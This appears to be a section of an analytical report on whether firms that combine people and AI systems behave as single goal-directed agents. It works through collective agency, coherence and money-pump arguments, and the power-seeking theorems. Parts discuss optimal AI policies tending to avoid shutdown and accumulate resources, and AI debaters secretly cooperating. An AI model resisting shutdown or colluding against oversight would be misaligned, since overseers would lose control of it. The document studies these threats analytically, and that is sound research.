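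The proposition applies most easily to a firm with no one paying attention. Suppose the Monday planning run always proposes a new branch in the largest town without one, and the system automatically approves it. While new branches bring in customers, the firm seems to seek higher sales. If branches start taking customers from each other, it will keep opening them. Like the rock in the pipe, the firm was well suited to a result without being sensitive to that result. An owner who notices the problem and changes the rule breaks the third condition, and so might an AI system that revises the rule itself.

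If the condition is broken, the proposition no longer rules out that the group is an agent, but this doesn't establish that it is one. Even a shared goal may not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, two agents with the same utility function each choose between two options. They get 1 if both choose the first, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. If each takes the other's choice as fixed, both may stay with the first option, since switching alone would give them nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the second option for both, so it is not a valid model of the pair.

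The result changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the second option, and the single-agent model becomes valid. So whether the owner and a colleague who also wants profit act as one may depend on how each expects the other to respond, as well as on what they want.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried treating groups as agents in a computer simulation. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which chose a level of pollution. A citizen $i$ of country $c$ had the utility function

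$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}\,q_c-b_{ci}\,q_c^2-d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q$ is the total for all five. Citizens gained from some pollution at home, perhaps because it came with industry, but lost from too much of it and from pollution everywhere. The researchers intervened by lowering some citizens' values of $a_{ci}$, as a tax or an advertising campaign might.

They then replaced the citizens with five agents, one per country, each with a utility function of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn how changes in citizens' preferences should change the countries' preferences, and tested the predictions on another 500. Their baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would have occurred without an intervention.

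Each country made decisions in one of three ways. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments make it in their interest to be honest. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it chooses the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, it follows the preferences of one citizen drawn at random.

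| Mechanism | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is close to a check on the method. Adding up utility functions of this form produces another of the same form, so each country does act as a single agent, and the small error comes from learning the translation. Median voting is more informative because a country that votes this way was not guaranteed to behave like an agent of this type. Under a random dictator, treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than ignoring the interventions. Every citizen had a clear goal, but the country's behaviour depended on which citizen was chosen.

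The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes interventions have no effect. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well, but Jørgensen and colleagues don't make that comparison. They present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism.

It does suggest an answer for the owner and her two partners, who disagree about growth, cash and local jobs. If they set the yearly acquisitions budget at the median of their three figures, a model of the firm as one agent may predict the budget well. If instead whichever of them is in the office approves the AI's proposals, the firm is closer to the random dictator case, and an outsider would predict its decisions better by finding out who will be in the office that day.

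### Interfering with the kitchen-equipment firm

For the firm with one owner, the test would require predictions about what happens when someone interferes with her, the tasks or the approvals. The goal of profit predicts some responses and rules out others:

| Intervention | Expected if the whole seeks profit | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks:** remove the run that searches for suppliers | Another run or the owner finds them, if the search is worth its cost | The firm stops looking, although good suppliers are for sale |
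| **Tasks:** reword a request without changing its meaning | The same supplier | A different supplier |
| **Approvals:** allow only five purchases a month | The five most profitable | The first five on the list |
| **Approvals:** have a stand-in approve purchases for a month | Much the same purchases | Purchases that follow the stand-in's own tastes |
| **Owner:** tell her that new branches lose money | Fewer new branches | The same number of new branches |

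Rewording a request is a useful check because, as Ward notes, language models may change their behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt. The firm's behaviour would then change for reasons unrelated to profit.

Replacing the owner with a stand-in is the most useful intervention for deciding whether to attribute the goal to her or to the whole. If the firm keeps buying much the same things, its goal doesn't depend closely on her being there, and a forecaster can treat her as a replaceable part. If the purchases change to suit the stand-in, the goal belongs to whoever approves them, and the AI systems are better described as that person's tools. One month might not be enough to tell, because a polite stand-in may approve what the owner would have wanted.

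The owner's decision to go sailing counts against a model in which the whole always seeks profit. But one could translate the change in her preferences into a change in the whole's goal, as the simulation did when it changed citizens' preferences. If one may choose a new goal after each surprise, the triviality problem returns. The simulation avoided this by testing its translation on interventions that were not used to train the network. Someone studying a firm would similarly have to write down predictions before intervening.

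*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does not run this test on a firm and contains no experiments on human-AI systems. It only proposes applications to groups of language-model agents, such as checking whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other are secretly cooperating. Its models also describe equilibria, in which everyone's rules have settled into consistent responses to each other. An owner who reads a little less of each weekly list is still changing her rule, so a test result from January may not hold for the firm in June.

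Passing every intervention in the table wouldn't show that the firm's goal is open-ended. The simulated countries behaved like agents, yet each stopped favoring more pollution above some level. Suppose the firm earns $1 million a year. An owner who wants profit to grow forever and one who would stop at $2 million may make the same purchases for years. A windfall that took the firm to $3 million would distinguish these two goals, but a firm that kept expanding might still have a limit of $10 million.

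## Whether coherence arguments bind a human-AI system

A firm that passes every test for seeking profit this year might have a different goal next year, or no clear goal. Coherence arguments like Omohundro's give a reason to expect more stability, because avoidable losses should push a decision-maker towards one consistent set of preferences. But he was describing a machine that suffers the losses and can also change how it makes decisions. In a human-AI system, one person may suffer losses from an inconsistency that somebody else would have to correct.

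### Four axioms and a gym membership

The theorem behind these arguments is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, whose conditions one-off tasks meet trivially. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
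2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
4. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

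Anyone who wants to predict behaviour with the theorem must add an argument that breaking the axioms leads to losses, because the theorem doesn't cover losses. The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together are certain to leave the agent worse off.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an example in which an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to a basic membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, or $52 a year more than for the basic membership, and can't attend the classes. If the assistant would also choose the basic membership over the evening deal when offered just those two, its preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. A salesman who noticed could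 offer the basic membership back at $5.50 and repeat the sequence, raising the price by 50 cents each time.

An agent can avoid circular preferences and still want many different things. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that three pizza toppings can be ranked consistently in at least six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings would avoid paying for a series of trades that left it with the topping it started with.

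### Three partners and one building

The gym user can fix his problem by correcting the assistant. It is harder when three people share the decisions. Suppose the kitchen-equipment owner and her two partners have a spare building, which could be a showroom, a repair workshop or a source of rent. She still wants growth, the first partner wants cash, and the second wants local jobs:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
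|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Showroom | Tenant | Workshop |
| First partner | Tenant | Workshop | Showroom |
| Second partner | Workshop | Showroom | Tenant |

Each has an AI adviser that correctly works out which option suits its client better. They decide by majority. Two of the three prefer the showroom to a tenant, two prefer a tenant to the workshop, and two prefer the workshop to the showroom. Every individual ranking is transitive, but the group's is not. (The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.)

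The building starts as a showroom, and each conversion costs $6,000, which the three share equally:

| Vote | In favour | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the showroom into a workshop | Both partners | $6,000 |
| Replace the workshop with a tenant | Owner and first partner | $12,000 |
| Replace the tenant with a showroom | Owner and second partner | $18,000 |

The building is a showroom again, and each of them has lost $6,000, even though each was on the winning side in two of the three votes and nobody received bad advice.

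The three share the bill, though mechanics who lost their jobs when the workshop closed also bore some of the loss without a vote. No adviser would notice the waste while answering a question about a single vote, because each answer was right and the waste appears only when someone looks at all three votes together. A bookkeeper would see it at the end of the year, and so would an AI assigned to review past decisions.

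This problem is harder to fix than to notice. The partners could agree that any decision stands for five years, but the two who want the next change would lose by this, and they have a majority. They could also agree on an order of voting, but the order determines the result. If they choose between the showroom and a tenant and then compare the winner with the workshop, the workshop wins. If they begin with the tenant and the workshop, the showroom wins. An AI run that draws up the agenda could therefore decide the outcome by accident.

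Better forecasting would help. Suppose everyone knows that exactly these three votes are coming. The advisers can see that if the partners bring in a tenant at the second vote, the third vote will bring the showroom back. Two partners prefer the workshop to the showroom, so they vote to keep the workshop, and the firm pays for one conversion instead of three. This reasoning works backwards from the last vote, so it is less useful when nobody knows which vote will be the last.

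Such circles may not be common. If each voter were equally likely to have any of the six rankings, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18, would produce a circle. With four options, the chance that none beats all the others rises to one in nine. AI planners can easily produce dozens of options, which might make circles more frequent, although real partners' rankings aren't random. On some questions, circles can't occur. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters will never go in a circle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The partners' yearly acquisitions budget is probably like this.

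Many company boards also still vote by majority despite commercial competition, so the cyclic preferences that majority voting can produce must either do them little harm or come with benefits that make up for it. The philosopher Adam Bales makes this point in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), where he argues against the claim that advanced AI must act as if maximising expected utility. Democracies similarly survive among rival states although their preferences change with the governing party.

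### When a group can have one utility function

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what a group's preferences must look like if the group is to satisfy the axioms. His theorem has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the four axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

All members use the same probabilities. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, give or take a constant:

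$$U_{\text{group}}(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

If the group must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

The third condition means that the group's valuation of a lottery can depend only on each member's expected utility from it. The axioms also require the group to value an even chance of two lotteries halfway between the values it gives each one, and likewise for other odds. A valuation that meets both requirements has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

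Suppose that the partners put numbers on their preferences:

| | Showroom | Tenant | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| First partner | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second partner | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Sum with double weight for the first partner | 16 | 25 | 18 |
| Sum with double weight for the second partner | 22 | 15 | 24 |

Any fixed set of weights ends the circle of preferences, because each option then has a single total. But the theorem does not determine which weights to use, and the three sets here each rank a different option first. This is a more exact form of Drexler's difficulty about adding up utilities. The members might settle the weights by the size of their shares or by bargaining, but until they do, the group has no utility function to maximise.

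Reasonable groups sometimes don't want a weighted sum. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it ignores whether a procedure is fair. If two partners want the same corner office equally badly, and the group doesn't mind which of them gets it, they would probably prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them. A weighted sum can't express this preference, since it gives a coin toss between two equally good outcomes the same value as either outcome. The group presumably couldn't be pumped by being offered another toss for a fee after each result, because the partners would remember that they had already had a fair one. They care about how the decision was made as well as who gets the office.

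### When members expect different things

Harsanyi's result depends on everyone using the same probabilities. In the firm, the owner's AI adviser puts the chance of a port strike at 90 per cent, and the first partner's adviser puts it at 10 per cent. They make a bet. Each gives a lawyer $12,000, and the lawyer keeps $2,000 and hands the rest to the winner. The winner ends up $10,000 better off and the loser $12,000 worse off. If they care only about their own money, each values the bet at

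$$0.9\times 10{,}000-0.1\times 12{,}000=7{,}800$$

dollars, so both want it. But a single agent who owned both purses would lose $2,000 whether or not there was a strike. A group with equal weights would therefore refuse a bet that both its members want, whatever probability it gave to the strike.

Unequal weights can lead the group to accept this bet, but it will then refuse others that both partners expect to gain from. A group that used the owner's 90 per cent and gave her nine-tenths of the weight would accept this bet. It would refuse one in which the winner gains $1,000 and the loser pays $8,000, although each partner would still expect to gain $100.

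The problem is general. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if a group combines its members' probabilities separately from their utilities, it can't always respect their unanimous preferences unless it takes its probabilities from one member alone. Philippe Mongin (1995) obtained related results for probabilities inferred from an agent's choices. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that satisfies the axioms and respects unanimity has to adopt one member's preferences, and under a stricter version of unanimity even adopting one member's preferences doesn't work. One could reply that the group should ignore this kind of unanimity, since the owner and her partner agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin later called such agreement spurious.

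AI advisers could increase or reduce the disagreement. Advisers that are copies of one model and read the same news will tend to make the same forecast, so the group again meets Harsanyi's conditions. Different models might still disagree.

Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a machine should act for two principals who have different beliefs. He looked for policies that are efficient, meaning that no other policy is better by one principal's own expectations without being worse by the other's. An efficient policy does not keep the principals' weights fixed. It multiplies each one's starting weight by the probability that he or she gave to what the machine has since observed:

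$$\text{weight of principal } i \text{ after observations } h \;\propto\; w_i\,P_i(h)$$

Adding up the policy's value before anything has happened shows why. The part of the sum for the strike contains the owner's utility times her weight times her 90 per cent, plus the partner's utility times his weight times his 10 per cent. If they start with equal weights, she has nine times his weight once the strike happens, so the best plan for that case mostly serves her. If a new tariff then arrives, and she had given it a 20 per cent chance and he had given it 60 per cent, her advantage shrinks to 9 × 0.2 against 1 × 0.6, or three to one. Both would have agreed to this at the start, because each expected to be right.

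Such a group is therefore efficient but not coherent. It wastes nothing by its members' standards, but it doesn't maximise any fixed weighted sum of their utilities. An outsider who worked out the firm's goal in January would find a different one after the strike, even though neither partner wanted anything different.

### What happens when everyone has a veto

The three partners could instead require unanimous agreement to any change. Nobody could then make them pay for a series of changes that returns the building to its original use. No two partners rank the building's uses in the same order, and at least one objects to each possible change. They therefore keep whatever use they inherit, such as a workshop or a showroom.

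Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that such a committee is a counterexample to the usual coherence argument. In his example, one member cares only about pepperoni on a pizza and the other only about mushrooms. Together they prefer a pizza with both to a pizza with one, but they won't swap either topping for the other. Their joint preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them, yet nobody can exploit the committee. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

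He thinks markets work similarly. A market as a whole has no preference between two ways of dividing wealth among its traders, because the traders who would lose won't agree to the change. But the division affects what the market does next, so its behaviour depends on its history.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a broader claim in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He says the theorems cited in support of coherence arguments either don't concern avoidable losses or don't establish all the axioms. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern avoidable losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

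An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something. Thornley distinguishes indifference between two options from a preferential gap, where the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it contains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither if the egg comes with a dollar.

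A gap can lead to a loss if the person turns down the egg with the dollar in favour of the album, and later swaps the album for the egg without the dollar. But their preferences don't force them to make both choices. They can follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences.

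The policy does require a memory. In the kitchen-equipment firm, a run that started fresh each time couldn't follow it, but a run that checked a file of rejected offers could. For a human-AI system, keeping that file may be a much easier protection than working out a complete set of preferences.

Wentworth later changed his mind about vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members with vetoes have an incentive to make deals that leave them with one complete set of preferences. Their example uses themselves, with these utilities:

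| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They could agree that John will accept swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David will accept swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

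The deal has to be balanced, because David would lose if the swaps from anchovy to pepperoni were much more frequent than those from mushroom to anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell balance it by making the concessions random. Suppose John's veto would have blocked 30 swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would have blocked 60 from anchovy to pepperoni. John gives up his veto completely, and David gives up his with a probability of one half. On average they now make 30 swaps of each kind. They have anchovy as often as before, but 30 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and each expects to gain 30 units of utility.

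This does not refute Thornley's point about money pumps, because the committee without a deal misses a gain but loses nothing it has. The reply may also fit partners better than a single AI system, because the owner and her partners are separate people with something to trade. Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist shutdown, and Wentworth and Lorell think that such systems would tend to complete their preferences. But a preferential gap in one system need not come from two parts that each hold a veto. If it doesn't, the system contains no parties that could gain from a deal.

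The three partners may still fail to trade. A partner who loses the random draw might not keep his word, so the others need an enforceable contract, and drafting one costs money. A deal worth $4,000 to the three of them isn't worthwhile if lawyers charge $5,000 to draft the contract, but it would be if AI runs could draft it for $200. Cheap AI work could therefore make a group with vetoes act more like a single agent.

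Wentworth and Lorell say their argument is intuitive and still needs rigorous treatment. They also assume that the members agree about which offers will come. They suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible again when beliefs differ. But bets move resources towards whoever forecast correctly, much as Critch's policy moves weight, so the group might not have a fixed goal after such a deal.

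### Consistency and having a goal

Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even if a human-AI system satisfied all four axioms, this would not show that it was pursuing a goal. A robot that only twitches can satisfy them, and so can a firm that always picks the first option on a list, because the axioms don't restrict what an agent's preferences can be about. Shah has added that in a world without chance, the axioms require little more than transitivity, and that it would be strange if transitivity alone made AI dangerous.

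Grace accepts the logical point but thinks it is more useful to ask how likely different behaviours are. An observer can always invent preferences that fit what an agent does, but an agent whose actual preferences conflict will have reason to change. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we would expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

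She describes three ways pressure towards coherence can act. Agents may correct their own preferences, the people or processes that make them may do so, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that the result will usually be a less conflicted version of what was there before. An agent that trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to conclude that its only goal was always to make the exact trades it made. Because it no longer works against itself, it will usually pursue its goals more effectively.

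One of Grace's examples involves a simple human-AI system. A person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then his AI system buys him one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The person and the AI system may each be consistent by their own standards, but together they could have done better. He therefore has a reason to change the AI system, even though it has no reason to change itself.

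Developers also push AI systems toward coherence through training. If they grade a system by its results, they penalise habits such as paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. But this training applies to the AI model, not to three partners and their advisers as a unit. Two well-trained advisers can still recommend opposite purchases if their clients want opposite things.

Grace does not claim that this pressure always makes agents coherent. People have had a very long time to become coherent and still haven't. In a test devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89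 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so this pair of preferences violates independence.

Bales gives further reasons to expect the pressure to be limited. An inconsistency does no harm unless somebody can exploit it, and people who want to exploit others usually have easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better information. The effort of removing it could also go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. Acting exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would in a detailed model of the world may even require more computation than any system could perform. He adds that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, but the penny is all it is certain to lose, and it may think avoiding the risk is worth that much.

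Bales concludes that such pressure may bring an advanced system closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a real danger. To learn anything about the system's behaviour, we would also need to know what kinds of goals it is likely to have. Thorstad cites Bales's work as one reason to doubt the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help achieve the agent's goals.

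### One owner, a vote or a veto

Coherence arguments apply best to a human-AI system in which one owner has full control, because she pays for its inconsistencies and can correct them without asking anyone. When the supplier runs took the firm from A to B to C and back to A for $1,500, she could have prevented this by writing down how much she values price, quality and delivery, and giving the same note to every run. Whether she bothers depends on the cost. If she has 1,000 tasks a year and checking each against past decisions costs $3, she would spend $3,000 to save $1,500. At 30 cents a check she would spend only $300, so the system should become more consistent as AI gets cheaper. But it would become consistent with her preferences, so the argument gives no reason to attribute a separate goal to the system. The argument also has little force if she has stopped reading what she approves,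 since she then pays for mistakes that nobody is looking for.

The pressure toward coherence is much weaker for a group of people who vote. Every member loses when the group's choices go in a cycle, but any way of ending the cycle overrides a majority. Bales describes a similar problem for an AI system with circular preferences that is designing its successor. A consistent successor would lack one of those preferences, so it might spend resources to get something the original system likes less than what it already has. The partners can behave like one agent on questions such as the size of a budget, or on everything if they agree on weights and forecasts. Otherwise, a forecaster should find out who sets the agenda.

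Several people who each hold a veto can avoid sure losses without sharing a utility function. They have some incentive to bargain their way to a shared one, and AI may make the bargaining easier, but if they stay as they are, they only forgo the extra gains. If their forecasts differ, even an efficient bargain may leave them with a goal that changes over time, depending on whose forecasts turn out to be right.

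Coherence does not make a goal open-ended in any of these cases. The owner who would stop at $2 million of yearly profit can satisfy all four axioms. She could be maximising the expected value of a utility function that rises with profit up to $2 million and stays level after that. She might want some reserves in case of a bad year, but she could turn down a third million without being inconsistent.

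Combining people's goals can, however, give the whole system an open-ended goal even when most of its members' goals are not open-ended. Suppose the first partner wants only to pay for his museum and the second wants only 200 secure jobs in her town, while the owner wants profit to grow forever. In a weighted sum of their utilities, the museum and the jobs add nothing more once the firm has provided them, but the owner's part keeps rising with profit, however small her weight is. The two partners would also have no reason to veto further growth unless it threatened the museum or the jobs.

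## Whether the power-seeking theorems cover a human-AI system

An open-ended goal gives a firm a use for more resources. The power-seeking theorems are more general than that argument, because they concern what a chooser will tend to do when nobody knows its goal. If they covered human-AI systems, a forecaster could expect the kitchen-equipment firm to seek power without finding out what the three partners want. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). Its model has one chooser, so it is unclear how much of the proof still holds when a person and several AI systems choose together, or when several people vote.

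### A fork with four outcomes

The model is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states. The chooser picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The distant future matters almost as much as the next step when $\gamma$ is close to 1, and hardly at all when it is close to 0.

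Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm can either stop trading for good or continue. If it continues, it can then settle permanently into one of three states: a chain of showrooms, a delivery company or a manufacturer.

To measure power in a state $s$, Turner and colleagues imagine many possible reward functions $R$, work out how well an optimal policy would do from $s$ under each one, and take the average:

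$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward from following an optimal policy. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself because the chooser cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a firm that has stopped gets an average reward of 1/2, since it has only one future. A firm that has decided to continue can pick the best of three futures, and the highest of three rewards averages 3/4. Continuing therefore gives the firm more power.

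This result depends on the choice of reward functions. If we averaged only over functions that reward being closed, the closed state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this choice by using the same kind of symmetry as in the delivery-service example. Swapping the values of stopping and showrooms turns any case where stopping is best into one where continuing is best. So across all possible arrangements of any four values, at least as many favour continuing as favour stopping. If all four values differ, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour continuing.

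This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among the rearrangements, which the action with more options always wins or ties. The vote is not a forecast, and they point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

In more complicated worlds, the argument requires that the futures available after one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other. Exact copies are rare, so the main theorem considers an agent that maximizes only its average reward over unlimited time. Only the states the agent can settle into affect that average. Shutdown leaves the agent stuck in a single state, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown if the agent can reach other states.

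Patience is important here because a firm that counted only the next step would compare being closed with the first year of continuing, and random values are as likely to favour one as the other. A bounded run in which nothing after the deliverable has value is in much the same position. Even for a patient chooser, seeking power can be a detour under most reward functions, because the measure of power is an average over reward functions and a few with very large gains can raise it.

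### Checking the premises against the firm

If one owner reads every proposal, the firm comes close to having a single chooser. Its policy is her rule for assigning and approving tasks, and her AI runs add to the actions she can take. The proof requires the choices in different states to fit together as parts of one plan, though several people or machines can carry it out. Three partners who outvote each other in turn have no such plan.

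The model also assumes a single reward function that never changes, but the owner may decide at sixty that she would rather go sailing. We could keep the reward function fixed by making her mood part of the state, then rewarding profit while she is ambitious and free time once she is tired. An optimal policy would then let her retire. If we instead rewarded profit in every state, an optimal policy would try to prevent her change of heart. The theorem takes the reward function as given, so we can't use it to decide which description is right.

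Her goal of ever-growing profit doesn't quite fit the model either, because a finite number of states puts a ceiling on profit. This may not matter much in practice if the ceiling is high enough.

Nor does the firm choose optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem on retargetable procedures doesn't require it to.

The hardest premise to defend is that everyone outside the chooser is part of an environment with fixed probabilities. This is reasonable for customers, who will buy roughly as many pans next year whatever the firm is planning, but less so for a rival who sees the firm buy two warehouses, guesses that it wants a third and outbids it. If the rival always responded by the same rule, the probabilities could include that rule, but a rival who is also trying to predict the firm may change it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal policies tend to accumulate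 resources at other agents' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

### Putting the owner inside the boundary

If we apply the theorem to the AI model alone, its owner is part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. Switching the model off puts it in a state where it can do nothing more, and under most reward functions an optimal model would avoid that state if it could.

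If the chooser is the owner and the AI together, switching off the AI is one of the chooser's own actions, like sending an employee home, and the theorem gives no reason to expect resistance to it. Shutdown would have to mean a state in which neither the owner nor the AI can do anything further. Even bankruptcy would not qualify, because she would still have her contacts and her knowledge of the pan trade.

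Moving the boundary can reverse the prediction. For the firm, closing is one outcome and continuing leads to three. Suppose that closing would free the owner to sail, teach, enter politics, start another business or look after her grandchildren, none of which she would have time for if she continued. Five of the eight outcomes now require closing, so with random values an optimal chooser closes the firm five times in eight. The same reasoning predicts that a firm considered by itself will probably continue, but that an owner with these options will probably close it.

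The boundary also determines whose options count. Suppose the owner used to choose among four plans a year. With AI, the firm could carry out any of sixteen, but a planning run now picks one and she only approves or rejects it. The firm now has more options, but she has fewer. If she could easily ask for any of the other fifteen, all sixteen would be hers. The formal measure for the whole firm does not reflect this difference, because it is calculated as if the planning run's proposals and her approvals always combine in the best possible way. It can therefore include futures that nobody in the firm would bring about.

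A firm can gain power over people outside it with little change in its score. If the firm buys three of the four warehouses in a town, a competitor who could have rented any of the four now has one choice. The competitor has lost a great deal, but the firm's score may rise only slightly because it can use only so many warehouses.

### When several people must agree

The following calculation is original to this report. It uses the earlier fork, where stopping leads to one outcome and continuing leads to three, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so a single optimiser continues with probability 3/4. If the firm instead has two or three members with independent values, each member wants to continue when they prefer their favourite of the three outcomes to stopping.

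| Rule for deciding | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing needs everyone's consent | 3/4 | 9/16 | 27/64 |
| A majority decides | 3/4 | – | 27/32 |
| Stopping needs everyone's consent | 3/4 | 15/16 | 63/64 |
| Members add up their values and pick the highest total | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If continuing needs everyone's consent, the probability that the firm continues is 3/4 raised to the power of the number of members. If stopping needs everyone's consent, the probability that it stops is 1/16 with two members and 1/64 with three. Every member in the table is perfectly rational, yet a firm with three members continues 42 per cent of the time under the first rule and 98 per cent under the second, so the decision rule matters as much as the members' rationality.

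The symmetry argument fails when continuing needs both members' consent. Suppose the owner most wants to stop and her partner most wants showrooms. They stop. If we swap the values of stopping and showrooms for both of them, the owner wants showrooms and the partner wants to stop, so they stop again. With a single chooser, the same swap always turns a case of stopping into a case of continuing.

The argument works again if the members add up their values, because the four totals are as interchangeable as one person's values. The group then has a single utility function, and the theorem covers it. The result is also 3/4 under every rule if all the members have identical values.

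These figures are too favourable to continuing in one respect. Each member judged it by their own favourite outcome, but the firm can become only one of the three things. Suppose instead that the owner will choose which. She still wants to continue with probability 3/4. Her partner must compare stopping with the one outcome she picks, for reasons unrelated to his, so he wants to continue with probability 1/2. If both must agree, the probability of continuing falls from 9/16 to 3/8, because additional options are valuable mainly to the person who chooses among them.

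How a firm uses AI can change which rule it follows. If all three partners must approve each bounded task, the work continues only when everyone agrees. If the tasks instead renew automatically, the work stops only when all three partners sign to cancel. On the figures in the table, switching to automatic renewal would raise the chance of continuing from 27/64 to 63/64, without any change in the partners' goals or the AI's abilities.

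### Measuring each participant's power

Researchers have extended the measure of power to several agents in a few ways. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, defines a player's power as the best average result the player could get, over a range of possible goals, if everyone else's strategies stayed the same. He considers single-round games in which the players choose independently and everyone knows how likely each combination of goals is.

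His main result is about constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always a loss for others. The players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only if every player is responding optimally to the rest. Suppose two shops compete for 100 customers and care only about how many they get. The cheaper shop gets all of them, and if their prices are equal, each gets half. If both charge high prices, each could win all 100 by cutting its own, so their powers add up to 200. If both charge low prices, neither can get more than 50, so their powers add up to 100.

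If only one shop cuts its price, its own power stays at 100, because cutting the price was already an option. The other shop's power falls from 100 to 50. On this measure, an AI adviser that helped the kitchen-equipment owner choose better among the actions she already had would reduce her rivals' power and leave hers unchanged. Her power would rise only if the AI also made new actions possible.

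An owner and her AI runs mostly work towards the same thing, so constant-sum games suit them less well than they suit a firm and its rival. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games as one extreme and games with identical payoffs as the other. It reports a partial result that power is not scarce when payoffs are identical.

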